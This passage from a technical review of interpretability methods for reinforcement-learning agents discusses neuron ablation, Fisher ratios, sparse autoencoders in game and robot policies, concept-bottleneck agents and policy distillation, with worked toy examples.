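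They also found that individual neurons' activations correlated only weakly with the agent's actions in the tasks with a cart, even when the agent performed well. They conclude that how neurons interact matters more than what each one does alone. Since they removed neurons in blocks of at least 5%, their results don't show what any single neuron contributes.

The Pong agent in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has three active neurons, so each can be tested individually. The study uses the Fisher ratio to measure how well each neuron distinguishes the agent's actions. This ratio compares how much a neuron's activation differs between actions with how much it varies within each action. Neurons 42 and 47 have ratios of 0.72 and 0.80, while neuron 54 has only 0.014. Yet removing neuron 54 caused the drop in score from 19.4 to 7.4 mentioned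 earlier, in a game where scores run from −21 to 21. Someone using the ratio to find neurons that control the agent would probably have missed it.

Neuron 54 must therefore affect the policy, even though the study classifies it as a value encoder. One possibility is that the next layer compares it with another neuron. In this invented example, the agent moves up when neuron A is more active than neuron B:

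| Neuron A | Neuron B | Action | Action with B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | up | up |
| 8 | 6 | up | up |
| 1 | 2 | down | up |
| 5 | 6 | down | up |

Neuron B has the values 2 and 6 for both actions, so its Fisher ratio is zero, but without it the agent never moves down. Neuron 54 could work the same way because another layer lies between it and the actions. In a Q-network's penultimate layer, the scores are simple sums, so a neuron's direct contribution is its whole effect on the scores in a given state.

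Part of the drop may also be a side effect of the ablation, because fixing neuron 54 at zero gives the next layer combinations of activations that it may never have received in training. Mean ablation would show how much this contributes to the drop.

Removing all the active neurons from the layer reduced every trained Pong agent in the study to −21, the lowest possible score. This result is informative for agents with a few active neurons, but much less so for agents where all 64 are active, because removing the whole layer cuts the policy off from the screen. One agent with three active neurons scored 14.8 after the other 61 were set to zero, compared with 15.2 before, so the three were nearly enough for normal play.

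The opposite case occurs in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. An agent that always moves up, without looking at the traffic, gets about 65% of the best possible score. One trained agent had four active neurons and scored 22.0, and it still scored 21.9 after the researcher removed all four. A second had five active neurons and scored 20.8, but scored zero without them. A third scored 21.1 with no active neurons, because the constants in the network were enough to make it move up. The first trained agent's four neurons might have formulas with perfect scores, even though the agent plays almost equally well without them.

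## Are single neurons the right thing to explain?

When Jiang and colleagues made their networks wider, the mean Jaccard score fell with each increase in width, although every network solved the task. In larger agents, the useful quantities may be spread over many neurons, so that no formula describes any single neuron well. Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such quantities, and in some robot policies they find named concepts this way where single neurons have none. Other researchers avoid the problem by building or training a policy that people can read directly.

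### What the choice of a small network means

Jiang and colleagues also varied the depth, and analysed the network with three layers of 64 neurons because three layers gave the highest mean score. Someone training a new agent would do well to choose a small network if it plays as well as a large one, because the small one is easier to explain. But someone with an existing agent cannot choose its layers, which are often wider, like those of the agents that Meyes and colleagues ablated. The published scores are therefore probably higher than the method would reach on most agents.

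The mean score can fall as a layer gets wider even if the number of well-described neurons stays the same. Suppose that 30 neurons in a layer of 64 score 0.9 and the other 34 score 0.4, for a mean of 0.63. If a layer of 256 has the same 30 high-scoring neurons and 226 that score 0.4, the mean drops to 0.46, but a reader could learn just as much from those 30.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that wider networks spread their knowledge over more neurons, and a linear probe could test this. A probe is a weighted sum of all the neurons in a layer, trained to predict a concept such as "both legs touch the ground". If probes predict the concept equally well in a narrow and a wide layer, but only the narrow layer has a single neuron that matches the concept, the wide layer has spread it over multiple neurons.

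### Why neurons and quantities need not match

Training changes a network according to its output, and each layer can combine the neurons below it in any proportion, so a useful quantity need not be stored in a single neuron. An invented pair of Blackjack neurons shows how much such a quantity can differ from either neuron's activation. Let $H$ be 1 if the player's sum is 20 or 21 and −1 otherwise. Let $T$ be 2 if the player's sum plus the dealer's card is even and −2 if it is odd. Neuron A's activation is $H + T$, and neuron B's is $H - T$.

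| Hand | $H$ | $T$ | A after ReLU | B after ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against a 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 against a 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 against a 10 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 against a 5 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A is active whenever the sum and the card add up to an even number. This happens in half of the 280 states, so a formula that is always true scores 0.5. Formulas with five concepts hardly do better, because they would have to list even and odd values one by one. The same is true of neuron B for odd numbers. Explaining the neurons separately misses the quantity that matters for play, which is the total of their two outputs. That total is above 2 exactly when the two-concept formula "sum is 20 OR sum is 21" is true.

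Each of these neurons also depends on two unrelated things, with odd and even numbers affecting whether it is on and the hand affecting how strongly. No sensible Blackjack agent would compute whether numbers are odd or even, but a trained network could mix in a weighted sum of several variables in the same way.

Neurons can also mix quantities when a network represents more of them than a layer has neurons, so that each neuron carries parts of several. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea, which is called superposition. It works as long as few of the quantities occur at the same time. Superposition may explain some of the image units that respond to unrelated things, which made up almost a third of those that Mu and Andreas inspected. A LunarLander agent with eight state variables and 64 neurons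 has less need to share neurons between quantities, though it may still spread quantities across several neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern, called a feature, is a direction with one number per neuron, so it can describe a quantity spread over several neurons.

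Take a layer with two neurons that represents three quantities, each with its own direction:

| Quantity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leg contact | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Falling fast | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Strong tilt | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 is active for leg contact and for a fast fall, and neither neuron is active for a strong tilt. Suppose that the craft is falling fast, with a strength of 2, so the activations are (−1.73, 1). The autoencoder then does the following:

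1. It multiplies the activations by each direction and adds up the results, which gives about −1 for leg contact, 2 for falling fast and −1 for strong tilt.
2. It applies ReLU, which leaves (0, 2, 0). Only "falling fast" is on.
3. It multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds them up, which gives back (−1.73, 1).

In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the autoencoder has to learn them. Researchers record the layer's activations $x$ in many states and train the autoencoder to minimize

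$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction from the last step, and $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$, with each direction scaled to length 1. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. Training uses no labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature means.

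The method is less accurate when several features are on at once. In a hard landing, which we would particularly want to explain accurately, the craft touches the ground while falling fast. If both features have strength 1, the activations are (0, 1). The same steps give each feature a value of only 0.5, so the reconstruction has half the correct strength.

A sparse autoencoder would not find the hidden quantity in the Blackjack pair either. After the ReLU, only one of the two neurons is on in any state. Two features that copy the neurons therefore reconstruct every state perfectly with one active feature, and the sparsity penalty does not favor replacing them with their sum.

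### Features in a game agent

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent moves coloured shapes into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines whether each move is accepted. They used two rules, and the correct bucket for every shape differs between them. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent is not told which rule applies and has to infer it from rejected moves.

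They trained the autoencoder on activations from the finished agent. For each chosen shape and bucket, they selected the features for which the concept is true in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature is active. They then joined these features with OR and measured the result on 10,000 held-out samples.

| | Concept true: share with a selected feature active | A selected feature active: share with concept true |
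|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 79% | 72% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51% |

The second column can fall below 80% because the features tend to be right in the same decisions and wrong in different ones. If two features are each active in ten decisions and share the eight correct ones, their combination is active in twelve decisions and right in eight of them, or 67%. The average Jaccard score is 0.51 for the bucket groups and about 0.60 for the shape groups. A feature that is always on would score about 0.25 if the agent used the four buckets equally often.

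Some single features have a more specific meaning. One is active when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1 at the start of an episode. This description is nearly a formula with three concepts (episode start, circle and bucket 1). About half of these moves succeed, as one would expect if the agent is trying out one of the two rules.

However, Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores, so some features may match the chosen bucket because of that training. They didn't silence any features or compare them with single neurons.

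### Features and neurons in robot policies

Ahmed and colleagues made that comparison in large robot policies that learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. The OpenVLA layer they studied has 4,096 numbers, and they trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for it, with about fifty active at once. They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and the feature was active at least 5% of the time the concept was true. Both conditions also had to hold in new episodes.

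No neuron in OpenVLA could be matched to a concept, but some dictionary features could. A dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no matches, so the number of candidates alone doesn't explain the features' success. In a physical robot running another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, features matched 14 concepts in one task at a point where individual activations matched none. Linear probes could read every concept there almost perfectly, so the information was present but spread across activations.

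The advantage of features over individual activations depends on the part of the network. In the part of a third policy that produces its movements, features matched 37 to 39 of 74 concepts, while individual activations matched up to 29. In $\pi_{0.5}$ on the robot, at an early stage of computing the movement, individual activations matched four concepts in each task and features matched none. Neurons close to the action may therefore be easier to explain than neurons further back, which is mildly encouraging for work on an agent's penultimate layer.

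These names also match their features much less closely than the formulas match the LunarLander neurons. A feature that barely meets both conditions is off in 95% of the states where its concept is true, and would have a Jaccard score of about 0.05.

To test whether the policy uses the features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed single features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Fixing other features raised that share by no more than 8 percentage points. In $\pi_{0.5}$, however, a feature named for movement in one direction made the arm move the opposite way. Anyone who relied on that name alone to steer the robot would get the axis right but the direction wrong.

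### Silencing features during robot control

Jin and colleagues tested whether robots fail when a feature is set to zero. They ranked features by how sharply their activity changes at key moments, such as when the gripper opens. They then zeroed the highest-ranked features, one at a time, and compared the results with those from zeroing randomly chosen features. They subtracted only the zeroed feature's contribution from the activations, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors didn't affect the result.

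| Where they silenced features | Success, unmodified | Success, top-ranked feature silenced | Success, random feature silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one late layer | 68% | 49% | 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, vision-language part, four layers | 97% | 94–96% | 96% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, movement part, four layers | 96% | 0–15% | 73–96% |

The random comparison shows that not every feature matters this much. But a random feature may be only weakly active, so silencing it changes the activations less. Jin and colleagues therefore ran another test with edits of equal size. In the movement part of $\pi_{0.5}$, reducing a selected feature to 60% of its value lowered success from 99% to 77%. An equally large change to one selected number in the layer lowered it to 83%, and one along a direction from principal component analysis lowered it to 79.5%. The feature had the largest effect, but not by much. In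 OpenVLA, none of these smaller edits clearly changed the success rate.

The features also aren't specific to the events used to identify them. Jin and colleagues chose features for one task, then suppressed them in that task and another. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell by 24 percentage points in the original task and by 27 in the other. A feature chosen because it changes when a gripper releases a bowl may be part of arm control in general.

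### Could a feature have a formula?

No published study seems to have fitted formulas with AND, OR and NOT to sparse-autoencoder features, which would mean combining concepts to match one feature. The closest work does the reverse, combining features to match one concept. Tan and colleagues do this, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches small groups of features to labelled properties of images. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that the feature that best matches a concept need not be best described by that concept. For example, the best feature for "falling fast" may respond mainly to fast falls near the ground, so that a different formula describes it better.

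The scoring from earlier sections would still work, since a feature is zero when it is off, but it would need far more states. If about 50 of 16,384 features are on at a time, the average feature is active in 0.3% of states, or 30 of 10,000. At most 1,000 features could pass the 5% activity cutoff. Collecting 500 active states for an average feature would take about 164,000 states.

With 26 concepts, the search itself would take minutes, with beam search scoring about 49 million formulas for the whole dictionary. With image concepts, the faster beam search by La Rosa and Gilpin takes 123 seconds per unit, so 16,384 features would take 23 days. Ordinary beam search would take about three years.

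### Objections to sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still lose information the policy needs. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in three OpenVLA layers with reconstructions that captured 91% to 99.9% of the variance, success fell from 68% to almost zero. In the late layer from the table, it fell to 35%. The same replacement did no harm in $\pi_{0.5}$, so researchers have to run this check for each agent. A formula for a neuron avoids the problem because it describes a number that the network itself computes.

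Unlike neuron 28, which is part of the agent, feature 21 is specific to one autoencoder. A second autoencoder, trained on the same activations from a different random start, may find other features. Jin and colleagues trained three per policy, and any two shared at most two of their five highest-ranked features. Ahmed and colleagues report more agreement, with two OpenVLA dictionaries sharing over 80% of their named features. This may be because features whose names hold in new episodes are more stable than features chosen by rank.

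Features also may not match human concepts. One concept may be split among several features, or a general feature may be inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when researchers changed the meaning of natural text in controlled ways, the set of active features did not change in step with the human concepts.

It is hard to tell whether newer autoencoders solve these problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined a standard set of tests for autoencoders on language models. At some settings, two of the measures got worse the longer an autoencoder trained, which would make an untrained one look best. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably detect differences among four similar designs.

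For an agent with 64 neurons, it makes sense to explain the neurons first and use probes to look for important concepts that no neuron matches. If the probes find many such concepts, a sparse autoencoder is worth trying, with the neurons and an untrained network as comparisons.

### Building the concepts into the agent

One can design an agent that must use concepts, instead of searching for them in a trained network. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such agents, called SCoBots. A SCoBot first turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Fixed functions then compute relations between objects, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these named quantities, and the researchers then convert the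 network into a decision tree.

In nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better. They also revealed a shortcut in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Ordinary agents that did this played well until the researchers hid the opponent, and then failed even to catch the ball. In a SCoBot, the researchers could see that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle, and they corrected its behaviour by removing that input.

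If a neuron's formula included the opponent's paddle, a researcher would still have to show that the neuron affects play, and would have no simple way to remove the dependence on the paddle. A SCoBot's tree is its policy, so the tree shows exactly how the agent chooses its actions. But somebody has to choose the concepts before training, and the agent can't use any others. Delfosse and colleagues also relied on software that reads the object positions from the game, as Ye and colleagues did for Boxing. And a SCoBot is a new agent, so training one doesn't explain an agent already in use.

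### Copying the agent into a readable policy

Policy distillation does start from an existing agent. Researchers train a simple policy, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum of the state variables, to choose the same actions as the network. A simple policy usually can't copy everything, so it matters which mistakes it makes. In the previous section's Blackjack example, the wrong choice lowers the value by 0.07 on 15 against a 9 and by 1.61, or 23 times as much, on 20 against a 9.

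Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, therefore take these costs into account. Their method uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward it brings than the network's average choice in that state. It also needs only recorded experience, whereas some earlier methods had to keep asking the network what it would do. They derive it from a lower bound on the simple policy's return:

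$$R_{\text{simple}} - R_{\text{network}} \ge A - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2$$

$A$ is the expected advantage of the simple policy's actions, $D$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. The bound is a sensible training goal but rarely a useful guarantee. For example, with the common value $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 0.1$, the last term is 4,950, while the total return can't exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1.

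A distilled policy covers every decision, while the eight published formulas cover a few neurons each agent happens to have. But the policy is only a copy of the network, so a tree that agrees with the network in 95% of states may still be wrong in the rare emergencies that matter most. Even perfect agreement does not show how the network reaches its decisions. A distilled policy also needs readable inputs. *ReShap* (2026) reduces Atari frames to 16 learned numbers before fitting a tree or a linear model, so a rule such as "number 7 is above 0.3" needs its own explanation, just as a neuron does.

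Blackjack does not even require distillation, because a table of the agent's choices in all 280 states shows when it will hit or stick. Examining the neurons is necessary only to learn how the network arrives at those choices, for instance whether the dealer's card affects them through neuron 17.
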